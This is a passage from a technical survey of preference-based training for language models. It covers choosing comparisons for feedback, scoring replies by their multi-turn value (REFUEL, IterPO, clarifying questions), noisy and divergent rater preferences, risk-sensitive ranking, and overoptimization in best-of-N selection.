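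Continual updating was also hard to get right. In earlier versions, performance collapsed after a certain amount of training. The reward model's signal for an answer was the answer's predicted chance of winning minus one half, so any answer predicted to be more likely to lose than win got a negative signal. Adding a small positive number to every signal prevented the collapse.

The paper's most striking figure is a thousandfold saving, with a million choices doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ choices,

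$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each system. Going from 20,000 choices to a million multiplies the exploring system's data by 50. For the saving to grow from tenfold to a thousandfold, this must be worth as much as multiplying the offline system's data by 5,000, from 200,000 to a billion. The exponent $b$ then has to be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring system, and both curves have to keep their shape far beyond the data.

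The formula also assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiments, all the curves seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. I would trust the tenfold result and treat the thousandfold one as a guess.

The 2026 system picks pairs in essentially the same way as infomax, which had lost to double Thompson sampling two years earlier. One possible reason the method did well this time is that the candidates came from a model that kept improving. Fewer of them would have been hopeless, so information about any of them was more likely to be useful.

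### Informative pairs can be poor training pairs

In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) also found that choosing comparisons carefully can reduce the amount of feedback needed. Each network in an ensemble picks the best of 20 answers. If the picks differ a lot, the system asks the rater. Otherwise it uses the ensemble's prediction as the label. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, AERO won 13.6% of comparisons on a standard benchmark after 6,800 questions to the rater, while ordinary online training on random pairs won 12.9% after 64,000. Part of the reduction comes from using the ensemble's predictions as labels. The choice of prompts also mattered, because the system did worse with the same number of questions when it chose at random which prompts to send to the rater.

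The gain can also be small. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for kinds of comparisons that past feedback covers poorly. After three rounds of training, their model had a win rate of 74.1% on prompts like those in training, against 72.5% for ordinary online training. Doubling the weight on the bonus lowered the win rate to 72.4%.

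The most serious evidence against double Thompson sampling comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers from 30 language models, used different methods to choose pairs of answers, and had another language model judge each pair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, and trained a separate reward model on the same data. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, first in the language model's average score on four tests and then in the reward model's score on one test.

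| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A likely best answer with a likely worst one | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. It found good answers, but it often paired two of them, and the small difference between them gave the language model little to learn from. Infomax also produced a worse language model than random choice, and Melikidze and colleagues considered its lead on the reward-model test too small to be significant. The last method in the table also uses Thompson sampling, but takes the highest-scoring answer from one draw and the lowest-scoring answer from another.

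These results are compatible with the 2024 study, where close comparisons between strong candidates helped because the reward model had to choose the best of 100 answers from a single language model. A language model that trains directly on the pairs seems to benefit more from clear contrasts. Asghari and colleagues' system provides both, because the rater sees the most uncertain pair while the language model also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. A developer therefore has to decide what the feedback is for before choosing how to explore.

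### Who sees the exploratory answers

While gathering feedback, Asghari and colleagues' system draws each token at random from the five most probable, which gives it varied answers to compare. In the final tests, it always takes the most probable token. Dwaracherla and colleagues also explored while collecting choices and then used best-of-100. In both studies, the exploration improved a final policy that did not explore.

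This separation avoids a problem that Slivkins and colleagues raise, that exploration can burden the current user for the benefit of later ones. A paid rater who reads reply B loses nothing if it is wrong, but someone with a broken spreadsheet might lose an afternoon. Singhal and colleagues say they did not study learning from the users of a live application, and their simulated rater, unlike real people, always gave the same verdict on the same pair. They also mention commercial systems that ask users to compare two responses. Such a system could show A and B side by side to learn about B while still giving the user A.

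## The case for judging a reply by the conversation it leads to

Even an error-free reward model could lead a system to send the wrong reply, because each score covers a single reply and the conversation may continue for several more. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation that predates today's chat products, notes that developers usually optimized neural dialogue systems on single turns and that these systems could not account for a conversation's long-term success.

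### Immediate rewards and Q-values

In a conversation, the states of the Markov decision process are transcripts and the actions are the assistant's replies. The next transcript is partly random, since one user may thank the assistant for a reply that another would complain about.

Suppose reply $a$ to transcript $s$ earns an immediate reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to a new transcript $s'$. Its Q-value under policy $\pi$ is

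$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s')\right],$$

where $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected discounted total of all later rewards if $\pi$ writes the rest of the assistant's replies.

A perfect one-turn reward model would give $r(s,a)$. Ranking replies by this reward is equivalent to ranking them by Q-value with $\gamma = 0$, which ignores everything after the current reply. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that developers who train chat models on one-turn scores in effect set $\gamma$ to zero. They call this an unexplained decision for systems that hold multi-turn conversations.

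Replies A and C from the spreadsheet example show how the two rankings can differ. Suppose their shrunk estimates equal their true immediate rewards, 0.68 for the standard fix and 0.59 for the clarifying question, and the conversation lasts one more exchange. The standard fix works for half of the users, and the next exchange is worth 0.9 if it worked and 0.1 if it didn't. After the clarifying question, 90% of users describe their problem well enough to get a reply worth 0.9, and the other 10% get one worth 0.4.

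| Reply | Reward now | Expected reward next | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (standard fix) | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| C (clarifying question) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 1.44 |

C scores 0.09 lower now but 0.35 higher in the next exchange, so it has the higher Q-value whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.26. Asking the question is still the better choice for a developer who values the next exchange only a third as much as this one.

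Which reply is better depends much more on what happens after C's question. If the assistant ignored the user's explanation and sent the standard fix anyway, the next exchange would be worth about 0.50, and C's total would fall to 1.09. A would then be the better reply, which is why the definition of a Q-value has to specify the policy that writes the later replies. C also loses its lead if everyone stays after reply A but more than about 31% of users leave after C's question.

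### Do models ask too few questions?

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that ordinary preference data teaches models to prefer replies like A. Raters see only the conversation so far when they rank candidates for the next turn, so they have to guess what a clarifying question would lead to. A complete answer that presumes too much can easily look better than the question.

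An alternative method ranks replies by what happens one exchange later. It takes a question with several accepted answers, such as one about "football", and simulates a user for each answer. A direct reply that suits one of two users scores 0.5. If the reply is a clarifying question, each simulated user responds, the model answers again, and the score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. Direct answers win ties, which discourages needless questions.

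Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on these labels. Their answers matched what users wanted 4 to 5% better than those of models trained on one-turn labels, as measured by the standard F1 score. This is a modest gain under favourable conditions, since the questions had answers of a few words and the simulated users knew exactly which answer they wanted.

More recent models still seldom ask clarifying questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed information from them. In the paper's example, a request for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article". They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none asked a question in more than 11% of these cases. Larger models did not consistently ask more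 often than smaller ones.

The training method DialogGRPO rewards a question for the information it brings out immediately and adds a look-ahead value, the average final result of several simulated continuations. After training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters asked questions about roughly 90% of the vague requests, up from 2%, and only about 5% of the complete ones. Prompting the model to ask more, instead of training it, also made it question 43% of the complete requests.

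On the vaguest requests, removing the look-ahead value from training lowered the F1 score for how well final answers covered the full request from 0.67 to 0.60, while removing the immediate reward lowered it only to 0.66. On requests that hid only the user's goal, the two removals had similar effects, lowering the score from 0.64 to 0.58 and 0.60 respectively. The simulated users always cooperated, so real users would probably give the assistant less information.

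### When one-turn choice is enough

Only the second term of the Q-value formula involves the future. If that term is the same for every candidate, it cancels out of the comparison, and the reply with the highest immediate reward also has the highest Q-value. This happens when replies have no effect on what comes next. For example, someone who pastes in unrelated sentences for translation, one at a time, will probably send the same next sentence whichever translation comes back.

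In *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a system that chooses which of several language models should answer each message. They write that choosing for the current turn alone is enough only if the user's future messages are independent of the earlier dialogue. They measured how much ignoring future turns harms the outcome in simulated conversations about general topics, online shopping and medicine, where a grader marked how much of the user's checklist the assistant had completed by the end.

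| Way of choosing the model | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model throughout | 77.6% | 72.6% |
| Best immediate result at each turn | 83.9% | 79.7% |
| Search through simulated continuations | 89.8% | 86.5% |

Choosing greedily one turn at a time produced about half of the total improvement, so a system can gain a lot from selection without looking ahead. The search produced the other half, but with the advantage of a simulated user and a grader that the test also used. A real system cannot try out continuations on the actual user before replying.

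### Raters may already look ahead

Knox and colleagues defend one-turn scores in a way that does not need the independence condition. Reward models learn from human choices, and people may choose the reply that they expect to work out best. If they do, the fitted scores are estimates of the *optimal advantage*,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where the star means that the best possible policy writes all the later replies. $V^*(s)$ is the same for every candidate reply to a given transcript, so ranking by advantage is the same as ranking by Q-value. Returning the top scorer is then correct for the whole conversation, and the choice of discount factor no longer matters.

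Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters in the example who judged only the immediate reward would prefer A to C 52% of the time. If they judged by the totals, they would prefer C to A 56% of the time. The developer would run the same training code in both cases but get opposite rankings.

Knox and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people's choices fit this account better than the usual one, but the experiments in their paper use artificial preferences in small grid-worlds. The 2024 work on clarifying questions, which Knox co-wrote, suggests that raters of chat replies do not look ahead well enough. Even raters who did look ahead well would be imagining an excellent follow-up. A clarifying question has a high optimal advantage if an ideal assistant would use the answer well, but it may be a poor choice for an assistant that won't.

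### REFUEL

A developer who doesn't want to rely on raters' foresight can score whole conversations. This makes it harder to tell which reply deserves the credit. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, offered an early solution called REFUEL, which compares two conversations that are identical up to one reply:

1. The current model holds a conversation with a simulated user.
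2. The system picks a turn at random and goes back to the transcript at that point.
3. The model writes a different reply there, and the new conversation continues to its end.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

The difference between the two final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the Q-values of the two replies. In a single pair, the reply with the lower Q-value can lead to the higher final reward, but training averages over many pairs. For C and A, the average difference would be 0.26.

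REFUEL then builds these differences into the language model itself. The ideal update multiplies the old probability of each reply by $e^{\eta Q}$ and rescales, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The rescaling factor is impractical to compute because it depends on every possible reply, but it is the same for both replies to one transcript and cancels when we compare them. Training therefore adjusts the new model until

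$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid s)}\right] \approx R - R',$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies and $R$ and $R'$ are the final rewards. With $\eta = 1$, an average difference of 0.26 would raise the odds of C against A by 30%. This avoids the separate network for estimating values that other methods need. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) names ArCHer and MTPO as two methods that use one.

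The model also generates its own side of the conversations it learns from. A common shortcut is to take finished transcripts from a dataset and train only the last reply. The earlier replies in those transcripts came from another model, so the training conversations differ from the ones the new model will produce, a mismatch known as covariate shift. For example, if the other model never asked clarifying questions, the new one would get no training in using the answers.

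Gao and colleagues tested REFUEL on Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. GPT-4 judged 500 conversations against the original 8B model's. The table shows the win rate at each turn, in per cent.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, last reply only, dataset transcripts | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| 8B, REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
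| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The model trained with the shortcut began well but had fallen behind the original by the fourth turn. REFUEL did worse on the first reply and better on all the others. Both of its ingredients seem to help. Training only the last reply on the model's own transcripts gave an average win rate of 54.2%, as did training replies at every turn on the dataset's transcripts. With 500 conversations, each turn's win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the combined gain of five points is more convincing than the gain from either ingredient alone.

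Gao and colleagues' 8B model was well behind the 70B model on average. They emphasize that it beat the 70B model in long conversations, but it led only at the fourth and fifth turns, by margins that chance could explain.

A second experiment fixed all the user's questions in advance, so replies could not affect what the user said. REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons with the original model on the UltraInteract dataset, against 73.4% for training only the last reply on the model's own transcripts. On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, the figures were 82.8% and 80.2%. The independence condition must therefore cover more than the user's messages. An early reply stays in the transcript, and a wrong formula in the first answer can cause an error in the third even if the user's questions stay the same. Part of the gain may also come simply from training on every turn. On UltraInteract,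 looking ahead from the dataset's transcripts produced a model that won only 34.4% of its comparisons.

REFUEL is theoretically guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that its training conversations cover. They must cover the policy's transcripts as well as its replies, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a better policy that leads conversations into situations the current model never reaches.

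### Turning a Q-value into a one-turn score

Training with REFUEL requires a conversation partner, and a simulated customer may behave quite unlike a real one. *Iterative Policy Optimization* presents a method, IterPO, that learns from logged conversations instead. The developer deploys the current model and records how each conversation turns out. For every reply in the log, the developer adds up the discounted rewards that followed, then trains a network to predict that total from the transcript and the reply. This is ordinary reward-model training with a different target. The network estimates $Q^\pi$ and can serve as the reward model in standard one-turn reinforcement learning. The developer then deploys the improved model and repeats the process.

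The policy improvement theorem explains why a one-turn method can improve whole conversations. Suppose that in every transcript the new policy's replies have an average $Q^\pi$ at least as high as the old policy's. If the new policy writes one reply and the old policy writes the rest, the expected total is then no lower than if the old policy had written them all. Letting the new policy write the second reply as well cannot lower the total, nor can each further reply. The new policy is therefore at least as good from any starting point.

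Best-of-N meets this requirement if the scores are exact Q-values for the base model. On average, the highest of N Q-values is at least as high as the Q-value of a single draw, so best-of-N does at least as well as the base model over the whole conversation. The objection that a good reply may lead to a bad conversation therefore applies to one-turn scores. A system can avoid this problem and still return its top-ranked reply every time.

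The tests of IterPO used six negotiation games between two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of which learned over four rounds of 400 conversations. The table compares the average discounted rewards in new scenarios for IterPO and a version that treated each turn as a separate problem.

| Game | Each turn separately | IterPO |
|---|---|---|
| Selling an item on Craigslist | 0.54 | 0.55 |
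| Splitting a sum of money | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreement between project partners | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The advantage was clear in about half of the games and negligible in the sale and the camping game. In the camping game, two other multi-turn methods scored above 0.5. In several games, the trained model learned to ask about its partner's priorities and then make a complete proposal early. That question is the equivalent of reply C in a negotiation, and the training did not reward it directly.

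*Turn-PPO* (2025) also treats the transcript as the state and the whole reply as the action, but trains a value network alongside the language model. Some methods add a separate reward for each turn. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), badly designed turn rewards lowered performance on customer-service tasks by up to 14 percentage points.

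### Errors in Q-values

An estimated Q-value can be wrong just as a one-turn score can, and choosing the highest estimate again favours replies whose values are overestimated. Suppose the estimates for A and C have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.30. The system then picks A 27% of the time and loses 0.07 per conversation on average, and the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.14. Choosing by immediate scores with standard errors of only 0.05 would pick A about 90% of the time and lose an average of 0.23 per conversation. The noisy Q-values do better here because they estimate the value of the conversation that follows, not just the immediate reply, but larger errors or more candidates could reverse the result.

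*Iterative Policy Optimization* gives a bound on the damage. If no estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$, and training finds the replies with the highest estimates, the new policy can be worse than the old one by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $20\epsilon$, so errors of 0.02 could lower the value of a conversation by as much as 0.4. The bound gets worse with longer horizons because a bad choice can recur at every turn. It also requires the error to be at most $\epsilon$ for every reply in every transcript, including replies the old model almost never wrote.

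Logged conversations contain little evidence about replies the deployed model rarely sends. If it nearly always sends the standard fix, the network learns what follows that fix, and its value estimates for other replies are unreliable. Best-of-N with a large N tends to find the replies with unreliable estimates. *Iterative Policy Optimization* suggests collecting some data with a more varied policy, for instance by prompting the model to vary its tone and reply length. The logged totals then come from conversations continued by the varied policy, so the developer has to correct them before using them as Q-values for the original model.

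## What random replies and outcomes change

The same reply can end one conversation well and another badly, and the same rater may choose differently on another day. This randomness is not in itself a reason to stop returning the top-ranked reply, because the expected total of a policy that mixes replies is a weighted average of their Q-values, which can't exceed the largest of them. In the two-turn example, the standard fix (A) has an expected total of 1.18 and the clarifying question (C) has 1.44. Choosing between them by coin toss gives 1.31, so always sending C is better, even though it sometimes turns out badly.

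The same argument works for every transcript. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) note in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that every finite Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. To find and follow that policy, an agent needs the correct expected values and a full view of the state. Thompson sampling randomizes because the values are still uncertain.

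Apart from the sampling of candidates, the randomness comes from people, both in the votes that train the reward model and in how each conversation continues.

### Noisy votes

Suppose 55% of raters would prefer one answer to another. If raters were evenly split, the share of $n$ votes for the first answer would have a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a lead of 5 percentage points to equal two standard errors, we need

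$$0.05 = 2\cdot\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}, \qquad n = 400.$$

Even then, a true 55% preference would produce a lead that large only about half the time. Producing one 80% of the time takes about 800 votes. If raters judged A and C by their immediate rewards, they would prefer A only 52% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 2,000 votes.

Datasets usually contain a few votes per pair, and individual votes are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. Ignoring ties, someone with an independent 80% chance of picking their favourite each time would also make the same choice twice 68% of the time.

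A reward model doesn't need 400 votes on every pair, because it learns from similar pairs. Averaging over many comparisons can hide much disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied comparisons of answers from six language models and found that two experts judging the same pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. When the two experts agreed and the two crowdworkers agreed, the groups still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs. Yet expert and crowd votes ranked the six models in the same order. Averaging helps best-of-N less, because best-of-N has to rank individual answers to one prompt.

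### Lucky rollouts

A developer can estimate a Q-value with a rollout, which is one simulation of the rest of the conversation. The rollout's total reward is an unbiased estimate of the Q-value, but it depends on luck. A rollout of A totals 1.58 if the standard fix works and 0.78 if it doesn't. A rollout of C totals 1.49 if the user explains the problem well and 0.99 otherwise. A system that runs one rollout of each and picks the one with the higher total will therefore pick A whenever the fix works, which is half the time. This lowers the average reward by 0.13 per conversation compared with always picking C.

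Averaging several rollouts of each reply reduces these mistakes.

| Rollouts per reply | How often A wins | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.01 |

Shorter rollouts are also less affected by chance, but they miss later effects. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes training an emotional support assistant by looking one to three turns ahead. Bo, Feng and colleagues argue that a single turn can miss delayed changes in the user, while a long horizon mixes in the effects of later replies.

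With one rollout each, the higher total averages 1.51, but the reply that received it is worth only 1.31 on average. Even the better reply is worth only 1.44. This is the optimizer's curse again, known in reinforcement learning as maximization bias. It can do more damage there because the standard method, Q-learning, estimates an action's value partly from the highest estimate in the next state, so an overestimate can spread to the estimates for earlier states.

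*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated this with roulette. The player could make any of 170 bets, each losing about 5 cents per dollar on average, or stop playing for a payoff of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, one version of Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22. REFUEL avoids this source of error because its training targets contain no maximum.

Van Hasselt's remedy is the double estimator, which uses one set of samples to choose the winner and another to value it. For A and C, the system uses one rollout of each to choose, then a fresh rollout of the winner to value it. The fresh total averages 1.31, which is correct for the replies the system picks but underestimates the 1.44 that the best reply would earn. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimator never overestimates the best option's value on average, and underestimates it whenever the first set of samples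 might pick a worse option.

The double estimator corrects the winner's value, but holding samples back can make the choice worse. With two rollouts per reply, A wins 26% of the time when both are used to choose, and 50% of the time when one is saved for valuation. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes a partial remedy called cross-fitting, which swaps the roles of the two sets and averages the results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that splitting the samples also works only if the estimates are unbiased. If the simulated users are more patient with questions than real ones, fresh rollouts will overvalue C too.

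Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, also found that better estimates did not lead to better choices. Their language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on new questions. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. But choosing a rewrite on half of the questions and keeping it only if it also scored higher on the other half did not produce better final instructions than the original rule.

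### Users who want different things

More votes help when raters are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but not when they want different answers. Suppose someone asks for a spreadsheet formula. A bare formula is worth 1 to the 60% of users who love it and 0 to the 40% who hate it, so its average value is 0.6. A formula with a short explanation is worth 0.7 to everyone. In a direct comparison, 60% of raters choose the bare formula, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.41 higher, even though its average value is lower.

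The votes don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If the 40% valued the bare formula at 0.5 instead of 0, its average would be 0.8 and it would be the better choice, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no deterministic method can always rank answers correctly by average value from comparisons like these, no matter how many there are. With unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that training a language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, follows the same rule.

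Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

Real raters often disagree because their tastes differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters had opposing preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. Ordinary reward models still predicted clear winners for these pairs, much as they did when the raters agreed.

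Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of values across users instead of a single score. In one version, a network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

and training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several possible values, so the range can have two peaks. Unlike the disagreement between reward models in an ensemble, this spread is not supposed to vanish as votes accumulate, because it represents differences in what people want.

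Ranking by mean alone would still put the bare formula ahead of the formula with an explanation, because in the normal version, an answer expected to win more than half of its votes against another must have the higher mean. The benefit therefore has to come from using the spread.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out another gap in the normal version. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The order of candidates also stays the same, but the developer can't tell what share of users would find an answer acceptable. They solve this by labeling individual answers as above or below two fixed levels of quality. If the levels are 0.3 and 0.7, and 84% of users would put an answer above the lower one and 50% above the higher one, its mean must be 0.7 and its standard deviation 0.4. The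 method improved best-of-N selection on preference data with many split votes. But the labels in those tests came from other reward models and language model judges, so the learned spreads may not describe real users well.

Other researchers replace the single ranking with separate rankings for different groups or users. According to the review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), some train a separate reward model for each group of raters, and others infer a user's tastes from a few choices. If the system knows which kind of user it is answering, it can return the top-ranked answer for that user.

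If the developer doesn't know the answers' average values, randomizing can give a better guarantee. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a training method achieves. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ measures how sharply votes respond to differences in value. For $\beta=10$, that limit is about 5. Nash learning reaches the limit by looking for a mixture of answers that no other allowed mixture would beat in a vote. For standard reward-model training, the worst-case ratio is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and it can grow exponentially if the policy must also stay close to the base model. These results are consistent with the rule about deterministic policies, because a developer who knew the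 average values could still return the best answer every time.

### Equal averages and unequal risks

Suppose a user wants to delete duplicate rows. A macro is worth 0.8 in 90% of cases and 0 in the other 10%, when it deletes the wrong data. Manual instructions are worth 0.75 in 80% of cases and 0.60 in the rest, when the user finds them tedious. Both replies average 0.72, so a rule based only on averages ranks them equally.

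A cautious developer could rank replies by a low quantile, such as the 5% quantile, which is the value that outcomes fall to or below 5% of the time. The macro's 5% quantile is 0 and the instructions' is 0.60, so the instructions rank higher. But at the 20% quantile the macro scores 0.80 and ranks higher, because the disasters are too rare to affect that value. The conditional value at risk, which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses in training, includes the disasters because it averages all the outcomes in the worst part of the range. Over the worst 20%, the macro averages 0.40 and the instructions 0.60.

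Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the quantile approach on a dataset in which half of the comparisons favored the more helpful reply and half favored the more harmless one, with no labels to distinguish the two kinds. A helpful but harmful reply should then get a wide range of values. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers.

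| Ranking rule | Harmful reply ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional model (several possible values), mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the quantile more than halved the distributional model's error rate on harmful replies without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. But ranking by a low quantile can reject good answers. It would place the formula with an explanation above the bare formula even if the users who disliked the bare one still valued it at 0.5, which would make it better on average. For the macro, a simpler remedy may be to give lost data a reward well below 0, if losing data is that bad. The instructions would then have the higher average without a special rule. With either remedy, the system still returns its top-ranked reply but ranks replies by a different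 number.

### When the system cannot see the user's situation

Suppose a wrong spreadsheet total has two equally common causes, each with its own fix. The assistant sees only the user's latest message, "it's still wrong". A deterministic policy sends the same fix every time, so half the users never get a correct total. An assistant that picks a fix at random each time, with equal odds, solves 75% of cases by the second reply and 94% by the fourth. An assistant that can also see its earlier replies sends the other fix second, which solves every case by the second reply.

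Singh and colleagues prove the general point with two situations that look identical to the system. In the first, action A earns 1 point and leads to the second situation, while action B loses 1 point and changes nothing. In the second, B earns 1 point and leads back to the first, while A loses 1 point and changes nothing. The table gives total rewards with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Policy | Total reward |
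|---|---|
| Always the same action, with a lucky start | −8 |
| Random action each time | 0 on average |
| Alternating actions, with an unlucky start | 8 |
| Best action, knowing the situation | 10 |

Scaling up the rewards makes the random policy's advantage over any fixed action arbitrarily large. Alternating between actions does better still, but it requires the system to remember its last action.

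Chat assistants normally see the whole transcript, but it may not reveal everything that matters. In Bo and colleagues' simulations, for example, the assistant can judge the user's hidden emotional state only from the messages. But if the policy can use the full history, that history can serve as the state, and some deterministic policy is again optimal. The assistant should then give the reply with the highest expected value given everything the user has written, and that reply may well be a question.

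The case for randomizing is stronger when the system has no record of earlier attempts, for instance when a user gives up on a bad answer and asks again in a new chat. With a very large N, best-of-N will probably return nearly the same answer. Soft best-of-N is more likely to return a different one, though a record of the failed attempt would help more.

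## How often more candidates make the answer worse

The regret bounds show that best-of-N can get worse as N grows, but not how often this happens. The frequency depends partly on what "worse" means, because best-of-1,000 can be worse than best-of-20 and still much better than no selection.

### The 2022 experiments with a simulated judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes with N. Human ratings were too expensive at that scale, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Finally, they ran best-of-N with the smaller models' scores and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

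The true reward first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, this curve fits the gain over the base model:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of gain and $\beta$ controls how quickly the gain fades. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak is at N = 19, about half of the peak gain remains at N = 1,000, and best-of-N falls to the base model's level at N of about 8,100.

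Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000, where its predictions remained accurate. True reward reached higher levels with larger reward models and with reward models trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar study with a 70-billion-parameter judge, newer reward models and prompts from users of a public chatbot comparison site. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward at any N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each extra comparison helped less. A formula with $\log M$ fitted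 almost equally well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy votes, so the exact law is uncertain.

The theory also limits how large N should be. Comparisons provide information about a limited number of answers, and once selection has used that information, moving further from the base model cannot raise the upper bound on true reward. The divergence of best-of-N from the base model grows like $\log N$, and the largest useful N grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Doubling N without collecting more comparisons may therefore bring no improvement.

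### Best-of-N as an average over score ranks

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, look for the conditions under which the true reward falls. They start from the curve that HedgeTune uses, $r^*(u)$, the average true reward at score rank $u$. The average true reward of best-of-N is then

$$V_N = \int_0^1 r^*(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

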